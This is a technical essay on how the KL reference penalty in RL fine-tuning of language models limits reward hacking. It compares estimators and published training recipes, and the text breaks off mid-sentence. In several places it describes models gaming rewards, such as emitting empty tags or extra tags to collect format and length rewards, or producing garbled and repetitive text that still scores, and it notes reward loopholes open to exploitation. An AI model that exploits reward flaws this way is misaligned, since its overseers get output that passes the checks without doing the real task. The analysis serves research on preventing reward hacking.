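The second part of the gradient exists because changing the weights also changes which answers the policy samples. Automatic differentiation misses this part because it treats the samples as fixed. Each placement of the KL penalty therefore supplies only one of the two parts, and whether that is enough depends on the KL estimate used.

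The results below need one more fact. The average of $s$ over the policy's own samples is zero, because probabilities always sum to one.

- **$k_1$ in the reward** gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln(\pi/\pi_0)\,s]$. This is the whole gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, since the missing half averages zero.
- **$k_1$ as a loss** gives only that missing half. Its derivative is $s$, in which the reference model no longer appears, so on average it exerts no force at all.
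- **$k_2$ as a loss** has the derivative $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)\,s$, the same as $k_1$ in the reward. The biased estimate gives the intended gradient.
- **$k_3$ as a loss** has the derivative $(1-\pi_0/\pi)\,s$. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is $-\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)$, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$.
- **$k_3$ in the reward** gives the intended gradient *minus* the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$.

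Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, treat these losses as bugs and find them in open-source projects, including TRL. They call the regularising effect of $k_3$ "completely incidental", and a small change to the formula shows why. Multiply the noise-reducing term $w-1$ by any constant $m$. The average value of the estimate stays correct, but the force it exerts as a loss is now $m$ times as strong. With $m=0$ it is $k_1$, and the force is gone. An engineer who adjusted $m$ to reduce noise would be adjusting the strength of the reference penalty without touching β. (Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ the "reverse" KL, which is the opposite of the usual name.)

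### What this does to an exploit

Each of these gradients multiplies $s$ by some number, and a larger number pushes that answer's probability down harder. Suppose the exploit in the two-answer example has risen from 0.001 to 0.5, so the honest answer has fallen from 0.999 to 0.5:

| Penalty | Multiplier | On the exploit | On the honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward, or $k_2$ as a loss | $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ | 6.2 | −0.7 | 6.9 |
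| $k_1$ as a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $k_3$ as a loss | $1-\pi_0/\pi$ | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $\pi_0/\pi-1+\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ | 5.2 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

Only the difference between the penalties on the two answers matters, because pushing both down equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. The reward favours the exploit by 1 point. At β = 0.5, the intended penalty pushes back by 0.5 × 6.9, or about 3.5, so the exploit becomes less likely. Using $k_3$ as a loss pushes back by 0.5 × 2.0 = 1, which cancels the reward, so the exploit stays at about 50% instead of falling to 0.7%.

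Tang and Munos give the general form of the policy that training approaches under $k_3$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{c-r(y)},$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the two-answer example gives the exploit's final probability at other strengths:

| β | Intended penalty | $k_3$ as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 3.2% |
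| 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.04 | nearly 100% | 96% |

When β is above about 1, both versions of the penalty contain the exploit. Between about 0.15 and 1, the intended penalty still gives real protection and $k_3$ gives much less. At 0.1 and below, neither protects, though $k_3$ does slightly better because penalising KL in its direction keeps the policy from abandoning the honest answer completely. DeepSeekMath's main run used a β of 0.04, so swapping the estimator would not have helped against an exploit worth a full point.

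Switching to $k_3$ weakens the penalty most for exploits that were rarest to begin with. Holding this exploit at 1% requires a β of about 0.43 with the intended penalty and 1.1 with $k_3$. If the exploit starts at one in a million, 0.11 is enough for the intended penalty, but $k_3$ still needs about 1. Once a behaviour has become common, its multiplier under $k_3$ is close to 1 whether it was once rare or almost unheard of, so $k_3$ discards most of the reference model's information about how strange the behaviour is.

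Penalties applied as a per-token loss have a separate problem when answers are many tokens long. Suppose an exploit takes ten tokens and training has doubled the probability of each, making the whole exploit 1,024 times as probable. A penalty in the reward is summed over the rest of the answer, so it counts $\ln 1{,}024\approx 6.9$ against the first token, because choosing that token leads to the other nine. As a loss, $k_2$ counts only the token's own doubling, 0.69, and $k_3$ counts 0.5. Tang and Munos point out that per-token losses give at best a partial derivative of the whole-answer divergence. Liu and colleagues prove that $k_2$ as a loss matches $k_1$ in the reward, but they treat the whole answer as one action.

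The placement of the KL penalty also determines whether β keeps the same weight relative to the reward. If one answer in a GRPO group of 64 finds the exploit and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, dividing by the standard deviation increases the gap between them from 1 to about 8. A penalty subtracted from the reward before this step is scaled up too. A separate loss term is not, so a nominal β of 0.5 acts like 0.06 on that prompt.

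When training makes several updates per batch, applying the KL penalty as a separate loss has one advantage over including it in the reward. When PPO's clip removes a token's contribution to the gradient, it also removes the effect of any penalty in the reward, whereas a separate loss is not clipped and still penalises divergence from the reference policy. But the later updates use samples from the policy that generated the batch, so the loss needs a correction factor, $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which Liu and colleagues say implementations commonly omit.

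### What the experiments measured

Tang and Munos compared the intended gradient with $k_3$ as a loss on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set with a reward for matching the correct answer. At β = 0.001, both reached about the same reward at the same distance from the reference model. $k_1$ as a loss gave the worst trade-off between reward and distance at every β, as expected of a penalty that does not restrain the policy. They suspect $k_3$ matched the intended gradient because the policy stayed close to its starting point, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal.

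The next experiment started the policy far from the reference. The reference was a 70-billion-parameter model, the policy was an 8-billion-parameter one, and the only goal was to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The correct per-token gradient reduced the divergence steadily, and whole-answer versions reduced it faster, but $k_3$ as a loss made little progress. This is the best experimental support for the algebra above, because it shows that $k_3$ does poorly at bringing a distant policy closer to the reference, as measured by the divergence the penalty is supposed to control. The experiment had no reward, so it did not test reward hacking.

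Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems, with fresh samples for every update and a strong β of 0.5. Runs with $k_1$ as a loss were almost the same as runs with no penalty. Runs with $k_2$ or $k_3$ had rewards well below those of the runs with no penalty. $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference model than $k_3$ did, and the rewards varied less.

The broadest comparison comes from Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

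| Penalty | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable | Best accuracy of the penalised runs |
| $k_3$ as a loss | Stable | Lower accuracy than $k_1$ in the reward |
| $k_1$ as a loss | Unstable at several settings | Like no penalty when stable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | – |

At β = 0.05, moving from $k_3$ as a loss to $k_1$ in the reward raised Qwen's accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy for both estimators, so $k_1$'s lead doesn't show that constraining the policy more improves accuracy in general. On a code-reasoning task, a third model did best with no penalty.

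The two-answer example helps explain the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward. When the exploit's probability reaches 99%, the honest answer's has fallen from 99.9% to 1%, and $k_3$ is 94 for the honest answer and 5.9 for the exploit. Subtracting these values from the reward penalises the honest answer, which the reference model prefers, sixteen times as heavily as the exploit. Once the exploit's probability passes about 89%, the penalty drives the policy further from the reference model.

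Shah and colleagues also ran training asynchronously, so that the answers came from policies several updates old. With Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle and β = 0.005, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ as a loss. So a reference penalty can stabilise training, and Hu (2025), in a blog post about choosing among the three estimators, gives training stability as a purpose of the penalty. But $k_3$ as a loss kept training stable while penalising the other direction of KL, so a test of stability can't show whether the penalty still guards against a faulty reward.

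None of these experiments measured reward hacking. The rewards came from checks against known answers, and the researchers compared accuracy, stability and distance from the reference model. The prediction that $k_3$ would allow more exploitation of a learned reward follows from the mathematics, but the researchers did not test it by training on a learned reward with each estimator and scoring the results with a better reward.

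### The case for $k_3$, and the corrections

There are good reasons to use $k_3$ as a loss. Its gradient is almost the intended one near the reference model, and it trained stably in all the runs just described. An engineer who trusts the reward may even want weak resistance to newly common behaviour. For example, when the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the multiplier is 1 instead of 6.2. Liu and colleagues concede that the looser constraint late in training might have practical benefits.

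A second argument is that penalising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ preserves variety, because it discourages $\pi$ from dropping behaviours that $\pi_0$ has. The evidence is mixed. Shah and colleagues found higher entropy with $k_3$ as a loss than with $k_1$ in the reward. Liu and colleagues found slightly lower entropy with $k_3$ than with $k_2$, which, at least for whole answers, should have the same gradient as $k_1$ in the reward.

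An estimator with a steady value can still have an unsteady gradient, so the argument from low noise is weaker than it looks. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001 and the policy still samples it, the intended gradient multiplier is −6.2, but $k_3$ gives −499. One such token can dominate a batch. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that these rare spikes derailed training with $k_3$ in language models that refine a whole text in parallel, while training with $k_2$ stayed smooth.

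These spikes are what led DeepSeek to change its own formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of the company's released models, multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. Since $\nabla_\theta\rho=\rho\,s$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\,k_3)=\rho\,\big(k_3+1-w\big)\,s=\rho\,\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\;s ,$$

which is the intended multiplier, corrected for samples that came from the last policy. The factor is needed even on a fresh batch. There ρ equals 1, but its derivative is $s$, and that supplies the half of the gradient that a loss normally leaves out. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same correction under the name K3++.

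Other fixes use $k_2$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$, so the logged KL estimate stays accurate and the gradient pushes the policy in the right direction. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which trains a model to cite retrieved evidence, replaces $k_3$ with $k_2$ and reports better stability and performance. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL also uses $k_2$ as its loss.

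DeepSeek presents its correction as one of its strategies for stabilising large-scale training, because the uncorrected penalty puts huge multipliers on tokens to which the policy now gives very little probability. The correction also restores the penalty's growing resistance to behaviour that was once rare. That could matter for the model's general tasks, where another model scores the answers against a rubric. For mathematics, DeepSeek's report recommends a weak penalty or none, so the correction has little or no effect there. The corrected penalty is also still a per-token loss. In the ten-token exploit above, it would count 0.69 against the first token, although the total for the whole exploit is 6.9.

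## Recipes that keep the reference penalty for stability

Some developers keep the reference penalty because their training runs collapse without it. This purpose calls for different settings than a defence against reward hacking would. To prevent collapse, developers look for the smallest coefficient that keeps the reward curve healthy, since a larger one slows learning. They can update the reference model to track the policy, because a recent version steadies training as well as an old one does. They can also switch the penalty off once the run no longer needs it. Published recipes include all three choices, and each does little to limit how far the policy ends up from its starting model.

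### A trillion-parameter model

The largest example is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token, to solve mathematics problems. Training started from a pretrained base model with no human reasoning to imitate, an approach known as zero RL. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format.

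A base model rarely reasons step by step, so the first stage of training had to make some very improbable tokens much more common. To allow this, Tang and colleagues loosened the limit on how far each training step could move the model. They replaced PPO's clip with a variant called CISPO, which keeps every token's gradient and only caps its weight, here at 5, with no lower bound. They also made 16 updates per batch at first, and later eight. In a comparison on a smaller model, CISPO learned faster than GRPO and DAPO but was the most prone to collapse.

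Tang and colleagues made up for this with a correction for the mismatch between the generating and training software, and a reference penalty with β = 0.0001 and the $k_3$ estimator, which they added to stabilise training. They describe the reference model as frozen in their methods section, but their list of settings shows that they replaced it every 400 steps with the latest checkpoint so that the reference "remains relevant as the policy improves". They report first-stage results at step 3,600, by which point training would have used nine reference models. If each interval had run to convergence, the result would match a single stage with β of about 0.00001.

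To test the penalty, they trained a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family with and without it. Without the penalty, the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens kept diverging, entropy collapsed, and the reward crashed. With it, the gap stayed small, entropy did not collapse, and the reward rose steadily. This is good evidence that their recipe needed something to keep training stable, but weaker evidence about the trillion-parameter model, because they ran the comparison only on the smaller one.

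The collapse involved the numerical mismatch, which large training systems already have a dedicated correction for. In a separate comparison, training with an ordinary probability ratio collapsed within about 800 steps. Training stayed stable until about step 2,700 with the IcePop correction, and throughout with the team's own correction. Tang and colleagues conclude that the correction and the penalty together mattered most for stability.

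The explanation given for why so small a penalty matters is that it limits the policy's overall drift. The asymmetric gradient of $k_3$ suggests a narrower explanation. When a token has become more common than under the reference model, the penalty pushes it back with a strength of at most β, here 0.0001, while a lone correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9. But if the policy samples a token that is now 10,000 times rarer than under the reference model, the push to restore it is about 1, which is comparable to an advantage. Rare tokens are also where the LongCat-Next team saw the two programs disagree most. So the penalty may have worked by keeping rare tokens from vanishing, while barely resisting increases in other tokens. No experiment has isolated this effect, but in the two-answer example, $k_3$ with β = 0.0001 lets the exploit settle at 99.99%.

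### The penalty and the judge

After the first stage, Tang and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem from the trained model, picked the shortest correct one, cut its redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. The new model wrote more concisely, and the gap between the two programs was much smaller. The second stage of reinforcement learning then dropped the reference penalty, on the grounds that it would "unnecessarily restrict further exploration". The third and last stage has no penalty either, so the recipe kept the penalty for about as long as stability was a problem.

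The reward also changed during training. At first, fixed rules compared each final answer with the known one. Later problems were harder, and their answers could take several valid forms, so the team replaced the rules with a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which judged whether each answer agreed with the reference solution.

Tang and colleagues leave it unclear whether the reference penalty was already gone when they introduced the judge. They say they introduced it "in later stages" but give no step number. If they mean the second and third stages of reinforcement learning, the penalty was already gone. But the first stage also switched to harder problems after 2,800 steps, while the penalty was still active, and they could have introduced the judge then. If so, training would have used both the judge and a penalty of 0.0001 for roughly the last 800 steps of that stage. Either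 way, the judge probably scored much of the later training with no reference penalty, assuming the team kept using the judge.

A judge that is given the correct answer is much harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, also rose from 88.1% to 92.5% during the second stage, which is some outside evidence that the judge wasn't rewarding a lot of nonsense. The increase doesn't rule out smaller exploits, such as poor reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

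### The smallest coefficient that prevents collapse

A year earlier, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, had also settled on β = 0.0001. They used GRPO to train small vision-language models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far the table is from the sofa. Training easily collapsed with β = 0, as their plot of the format reward shows, but not with β = 0.0001. Other teams had removed the penalty without trouble, and Liao and colleagues suggest that the nature of spatial questions may explain the difference.

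The same experiments also produced reward hacking. In one version, the prompt asked for a description of the video before the answer, and a format reward checked for the right tags. Some responses had empty tags where the description should have been and still received the reward. After the researchers added a reward for length, some responses became longer because they contained more empty tags.

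The researchers used β = 0.0001 unless they specified otherwise, so the penalty was presumably on throughout. Its failure to stop these tricks is unsurprising. By the bound for an ideal reference penalty, a coefficient of 0.0001 is guaranteed to keep a one-in-a-thousand behaviour below 1% only if that behaviour gains less than about 0.00023 points of reward. Almost any advantage from skipping the description would be larger. The study can't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped, because the researchers compared only two values of β, and did so to study collapse.

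A small penalty doesn't always prevent collapse, either. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a fresh batch for every update and β = 0.001, ten times the value in the two recipes above. The reward crashed to zero around step 900. The researchers' similar runs lasted only 800 steps, and this one would have seemed stable if they had stopped it there. They think the penalty limits the average deviation from the reference model but doesn't stop an occasional sample from having an outsized effect on the weights. They tried only one coefficient for this run, and a stronger penalty did restore stability in a related set-up. The smallest workable β therefore depends on the task, the algorithm and the length of the run, and a team can find it without learning anything about the size of the errors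 in its reward.

Engineers who watch for exploitation seem to choose higher values. Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026), based on training runs with one or a few GPUs, describes a failure called reference drift. The training reward rises steadily, the KL divergence from the reference model climbs without limit, and scores on held-out problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001 to prevent this, and at least 0.005 to prevent repetitive nonsense that scores well. These values are a practitioner's rules of thumb. They are ten and fifty times the coefficient that stabilised the visual-spatial models, but by the bound above, even 0.005 protects only against exploits worth about 0.01 points.

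### A reference that follows the policy

The 400-step replacement in Ring-Zero has a precedent in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that made zero RL well known. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the run used 26 reference models. The main account of the training gives no reason for the replacements. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of the main R1 model, DeepSeek kept the same β and replacement interval and set the clipping parameter ε to 10, which lets a token's probability rise elevenfold before clipping takes effect. Ring-Zero also combined a very loose step limit with a weak penalty toward a moving reference.

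If stability is the only aim, the reference model can be as recent as the policy that generated the last batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its own method with GRPO with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04, the same as in the main DeepSeekMath run. The experiments trained small models from scratch and had no earlier model to use as a reference, so the researchers measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task. The researchers explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the data used to compute its advantages while training reuses those data. It therefore limits how far the policy moves on each batch, although its formula looks the same as DeepSeekMath's.

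Other recipes fall in between. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* notes that EMA Policy Gradient uses a moving average of the policy's own weights as its reference model, so the reference follows the policy with a lag.

NVIDIA's ProRL, short for Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, replaces the reference at intervals to keep a long run from stalling. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, the KL divergence from a fixed reference builds up until the penalty dominates the objective and suppresses the useful part of the gradient. A reset brings the divergence back to zero. (The survey also describes the reference penalty as preventing excessive drift "per update", which is the step limit's job.)

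A second NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all eight of ProRL's, gives the same reason in more detail. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001. They argue for keeping the penalty when training starts from a model that already reasons coherently, because the penalty maintains entropy and protects against reward hacking by stopping the policy from "overfitting to spurious reward signals". They reset the reference model and the optimiser's internal state when validation scores dropped, progress stalled, or the KL divergence spiked.

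Stability and safety call for opposite responses to a spike in KL divergence. A team worried about spurious rewards has reason to stop and inspect the outputs when the policy suddenly moves away from the reference model. Resetting the reference to a policy from after the jump returns the divergence to zero, and the penalty then discourages departures from the new behaviour, whereas going back to a snapshot from before the jump discards the suspect updates. *Scaling Up RL* specifies only that the reference is reset to a more recent snapshot of the policy, not whether that snapshot predates the jump. Its team did monitor held-out scores on five kinds of task, which is a better check on exploitation than divergence alone.

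It is also doubtful that the penalty held training back. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by 0.01 points. A term that small can dominate only when the reward supplies almost no gradient, as it might on a plateau. The resets also cleared the optimiser's state, and the team often added data, changed the reward or drew more samples per prompt when resetting. Any of these changes could explain why progress resumed.

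Moving the reference can do more than loosen the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the current stage number. The two methods have the same optimum if every stage converges. The schedule beat a constant β, but resets gave a higher true reward than either. They attribute this to the penalty keeping the policy near a good region found in the previous stage. Verma advises against refreshing a reference model that is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, and recommends raising β or stopping earlier instead.

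### A schedule that ends at zero

In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) kept the original reference model but phased out the penalty. They trained a 31-billion-parameter model at JPMorganChase to turn questions into database queries, and gave it tools to run draft queries and inspect the data. β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero from step 80 onward. They did this to preserve entropy, because GRPO learns only from groups in which some answers score better than others.

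They compared this schedule with β = 0 throughout on a much smaller model. Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly, to 0.20, and accuracy kept improving past step 100, ending 2.09 percentage points higher than without the penalty. At 31 billion parameters, entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 even with the schedule, so the benefit there is less certain.

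An early reference penalty can improve the path that training takes, but once removed it has no effect on the optimum. In the two-answer example with a step limit of λ = 5, a reference penalty of β = 0.5 for only the first 80 updates keeps the exploit at 0.7% until update 80. The exploit then passes 50% by update 105 and reaches 96% by update 120. Without the reference penalty, it would have reached 96% at update 50, so the penalty delays this by 70 updates. This β is a hundred times the highest value that Kakkar and colleagues used.

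These are the settings side by side:

| Model | β | Reference model | Is the penalty still on at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | 0.0001 | Replaced every 400 steps | No, removed after the first stage |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | Yes |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.0001 | Replaced after stalls, drops or KL spikes | Yes |
| Visual-spatial models | 0.0001 | Fixed | Yes |
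| ReToolSQL | 0.005, then 0.001 | Fixed | No, zero from step 80 |

None of the five recipes combines a fixed reference, a KL coefficient (β) of at least 0.001 and a penalty that lasts to the end of training. A recipe with all three could still allow a lot of drift, because a penalty with a β of 0.001 is no stronger than the one Bai and colleagues thought might be unnecessary.

### Other safeguards against reward hacking

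These models did not necessarily hack their rewards. Most of the developers relied on safeguards other than the penalty, starting with the design of the reward. DeepSeek chose rule-checked rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen learned reward models get hacked in large-scale training. When Tang and colleagues tried a looser format rule, the model produced endless garbled text after its solutions. They fixed this by giving credit only to answers that ended properly. When NVIDIA's model began to repeat its answers without stopping, the team added a penalty for responses that failed to terminate. In each case, the developers noticed a specific fault and changed the reward rather than increasing β.

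Other methods can also replace the KL penalty as a way to reduce entropy collapse. *Scaling Up RL* compared a KL penalty of 0.0001, a higher upper limit on clipping, and an adaptive entropy bonus, and found that all three reduced it. A higher clipping limit lets the policy move further in each update, so a developer who wants only the stability benefit can get it without adding protection against drift.

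The recipes seldom measure reward hacking, so their results can't show how much the penalty protected against it. They report accuracy, entropy and whether training collapsed. For ReToolSQL, the main training reward and the final benchmark both check whether a query returns the same rows as the correct one, so a wrong query that happens to return the right rows passes both. Another part of the reward gives half a point if the model's list of relevant tables includes every table it needed. This part has no penalty for extra tables, so a model could earn the half point by listing every table in the database. Kakkar and colleagues don't report whether the model learned to do this, and their benchmark scores wouldn't show it.

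DeepSeek's second stage of training for R1 comes closest to a test of whether a reference penalty kept for stability also prevents reward hacking. The stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings, which included a KL coefficient of β = 0.001. DeepSeek used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. If the coefficient was among the settings it kept, DeepSeek had the reference penalty on and still didn't trust it to contain reward hacking.

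## Recipes that drop the reference penalty

A developer who uses the reference penalty only to keep training stable can drop it once something else keeps training stable. Many have done so since 2025, and β = 0 is now a common choice for training on rule-checked rewards. Most of their published reasons concern speed, cost or convention. One reason does address reward hacking, arguing that a fixed test, unlike a learned reward, doesn't become less reliable as the model moves away from its starting point. Recent audits of training tasks help show where that argument works well and where it works badly.

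### How zero became the usual value

TRL sets β = 0 by default because, according to Hugging Face, studies such as *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) have shown that the KL term in DeepSeekMath's formula is "not essential for training with GRPO". Hugging Face adds that leaving the term out has become common practice, as in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and *DAPO* (2025).

This explanation concerns whether training works. A model's reward can rise smoothly while the model learns to exploit it. The cited studies also used problems with checkable answers, but TRL sets β = 0 by default for every kind of reward, including learned reward models. Users could easily miss this default, because the manual's introduction still describes GRPO as maximising the advantage "while ensuring that the model remains close to the reference policy".

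Lambert lists a fixed default β of 0.05 for open-instruct, a library from the Allen Institute for AI. An engineer who moves an experiment from open-instruct to TRL and uses TRL's default settings turns off the reference penalty.

Developers of large models tend to give brief reasons for dropping the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a reasoning stage built on GRPO and a method called IcePop. The team removed the KL term from the original IcePop formula "to accelerate RL improvement".

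Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe a 12-billion-parameter coding model from JetBrains, also trained with β = 0, in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*. Their reason is that recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term", citing DAPO, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 among others. Following other teams is sensible when a team lacks the resources to test a setting itself. But the number of recipes with β = 0 overstates the evidence for that setting, since some teams chose it because others had.

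Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, did try a penalty when training their terminal agents. The tasks often took more than 20 steps, and runs often collapsed after training step 300. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, presents this trial as a measured trade-off in which the penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward. The paper mentions the trial in a single sentence, without the coefficient, and the final recipe has β = 0.

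According to Lambert, the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. But Xu and colleagues describe K2's training as an approximation of policy mirror descent, which penalises distance from the previous policy. The two accounts are consistent if Lambert means only the penalty for distance from a reference policy.

### Speed, memory and stability

Removing the penalty can speed up learning, because the penalty resists increases in the probability of correct answers as much as of exploits. The gain depends on the size of the coefficient, β. If training has raised a correct answer's probability from one in a million to 50%, an ideal penalty subtracts 13.1 × β points from its reward, which is 0.52 at DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 and 0.013 at DeepSeek-R1's 0.001. Out of a one-point reward, the first loss could slow learning noticeably, but the second probably wouldn't unless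 many small changes elsewhere in a long answer add to it.

The savings in memory and computation are more certain. A reference model is a full copy of the weights. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 18 gigabytes for a 9-billion-parameter model and about 1.5 terabytes for one the size of GLM-5. The copy also has to process every answer the policy generates.

Developers often accepted these drawbacks to keep training stable, and they now try to stabilize it by other means. Ivison and colleagues kept the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, sampled 32 answers per prompt, and replaced PPO's clip with a limit called DPPO.

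The GLM-5 team traced one kind of collapse to a component that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each new token. Some fast selection routines were non-deterministic, so the generating engine and the trainer could attend to different positions. After a few steps of training with these routines, performance dropped drastically and entropy fell sharply. A slightly slower deterministic routine fixed the problem. A reference penalty might have softened the collapse, but it couldn't have made the selection deterministic.

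### What IcePop and DPPO limit

IcePop is one correction for the gap between the generating engine and the trainer. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, $k=\pi_{\text{old}}/q$, if $k$ lies inside a chosen band, and otherwise sets the contribution to zero. GLM-5 used a band from 0.5 to 2, and Mellum 2 used one from 0.5 to 5. The "β = 2" in GLM-5's list of settings is the upper limit of its band, not a KL coefficient. In the LongCat-Next example, the engine gave a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01, so $k$ is at most about 0.025 and either band would exclude the token.

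Kojic and colleagues drop such tokens instead of capping the ratio because, in a mixture-of-experts model, an extreme $k$ often means that the two programs sent the token to different experts. With a capped ratio, the token would still affect the weight update, even though the mismatch has nothing to do with learning.

Both probabilities in $k$ come from the same weights, so IcePop doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. If the two programs agreed perfectly, $k$ would equal 1 for every token and IcePop would have no effect, however far the policy had moved.

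DPPO, short for Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, does measure movement. Qi and colleagues proposed it to fix the faults of PPO's clip, and *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) sets out the simplest version, which Ivison and colleagues used. For each sampled token, it takes the absolute difference between the current probability and the probability at generation:

$$D=|\pi-q|.$$

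The token's gradient becomes zero when $D$ exceeds a threshold δ and the update would increase $D$ further. The Tmax runs used δ = 0.1. A fall in the token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, which PPO's usual clip allows, exceeds this threshold. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is well under it, although the ratio of 100 would trigger the clip.

DPPO is also less sensitive to numerical noise because it uses a difference. If the engine gives a rare token a probability of 0.00001 and the trainer gives it 0.00003, their ratio is 3 and GLM-5's band would exclude the token. The difference is only 0.00002, so DPPO keeps it. Keeping rare tokens matters for learning because, Qi and colleagues argue, they drive much of a model's exploration.

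Suppose the exploit in the two-answer example is a single token, and training raises its probability as fast as DPPO allows. The first batch comes from the starting model, which gives the exploit a probability of 0.1%. The exploit scores well, so its gradient stays active until its probability passes 10.1%. The engine then generates the second batch with the new weights, so the comparison point becomes 10.1% and the limit rises to 20.1%.

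| Batch | Exploit's probability at generation | Probability at which DPPO stops the gradient | KL from the starting model at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 20.1% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 40.1% | 50.1% | 2.8 |
| 9 | 80.1% | 90.1% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 90.1% | No limit below 100% | 6.9 |

The difference $D$ never exceeds 0.1, yet the exploit takes over completely within ten batches. With a threshold δ of 0.01, it would take 100 batches. The starting model $\pi_0$ doesn't appear in the formula, so no choice of δ limits the distance from it. Real updates would usually be much smaller than DPPO allows, so the table shows what the rule permits, not a likely course of training.

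DPPO is also looser than PPO's clip on the behaviours that matter most for reward hacking. With a window of 20%, the clip would let the exploit's probability rise only from 0.1% to 0.12% in the first batch, and reaching 100% would take 38 batches. Replacing the clip with DPPO removes this limit on how quickly rare tokens can become more likely. This helps when the rare token begins a correct solution, but it gives a team less time to notice an exploit.

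DPPO also lacks a useful guarantee for a single update. Qi and colleagues prove a version of TRPO's bound for language models, in which the possible error grows with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a largest change of 0.1 per token, the possible error is about 20,000 times the largest possible reward. The version of DPPO in Tmax also treats all unsampled tokens as one group, so it can't detect probability moving from one of them to another.

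In the Tmax team's early experiments, training collapsed less with DPPO than with GRPO. But such replacements aren't always enough. Tang and colleagues saw a run with IcePop fail around step 2,700.

For agent tasks, where the engine may receive new weights several times while it generates one answer, the GLM-5 team combined the two kinds of check. It compared the current policy's token probabilities directly with those recorded at generation and dropped every token whose ratio fell outside a fixed band. This avoids storing many old checkpoints, but the comparison point still moves with the policy.

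The GLM-5 recipe does bring frozen models back at the very end. In its last stage, the checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers, and the usual advantage gives way to

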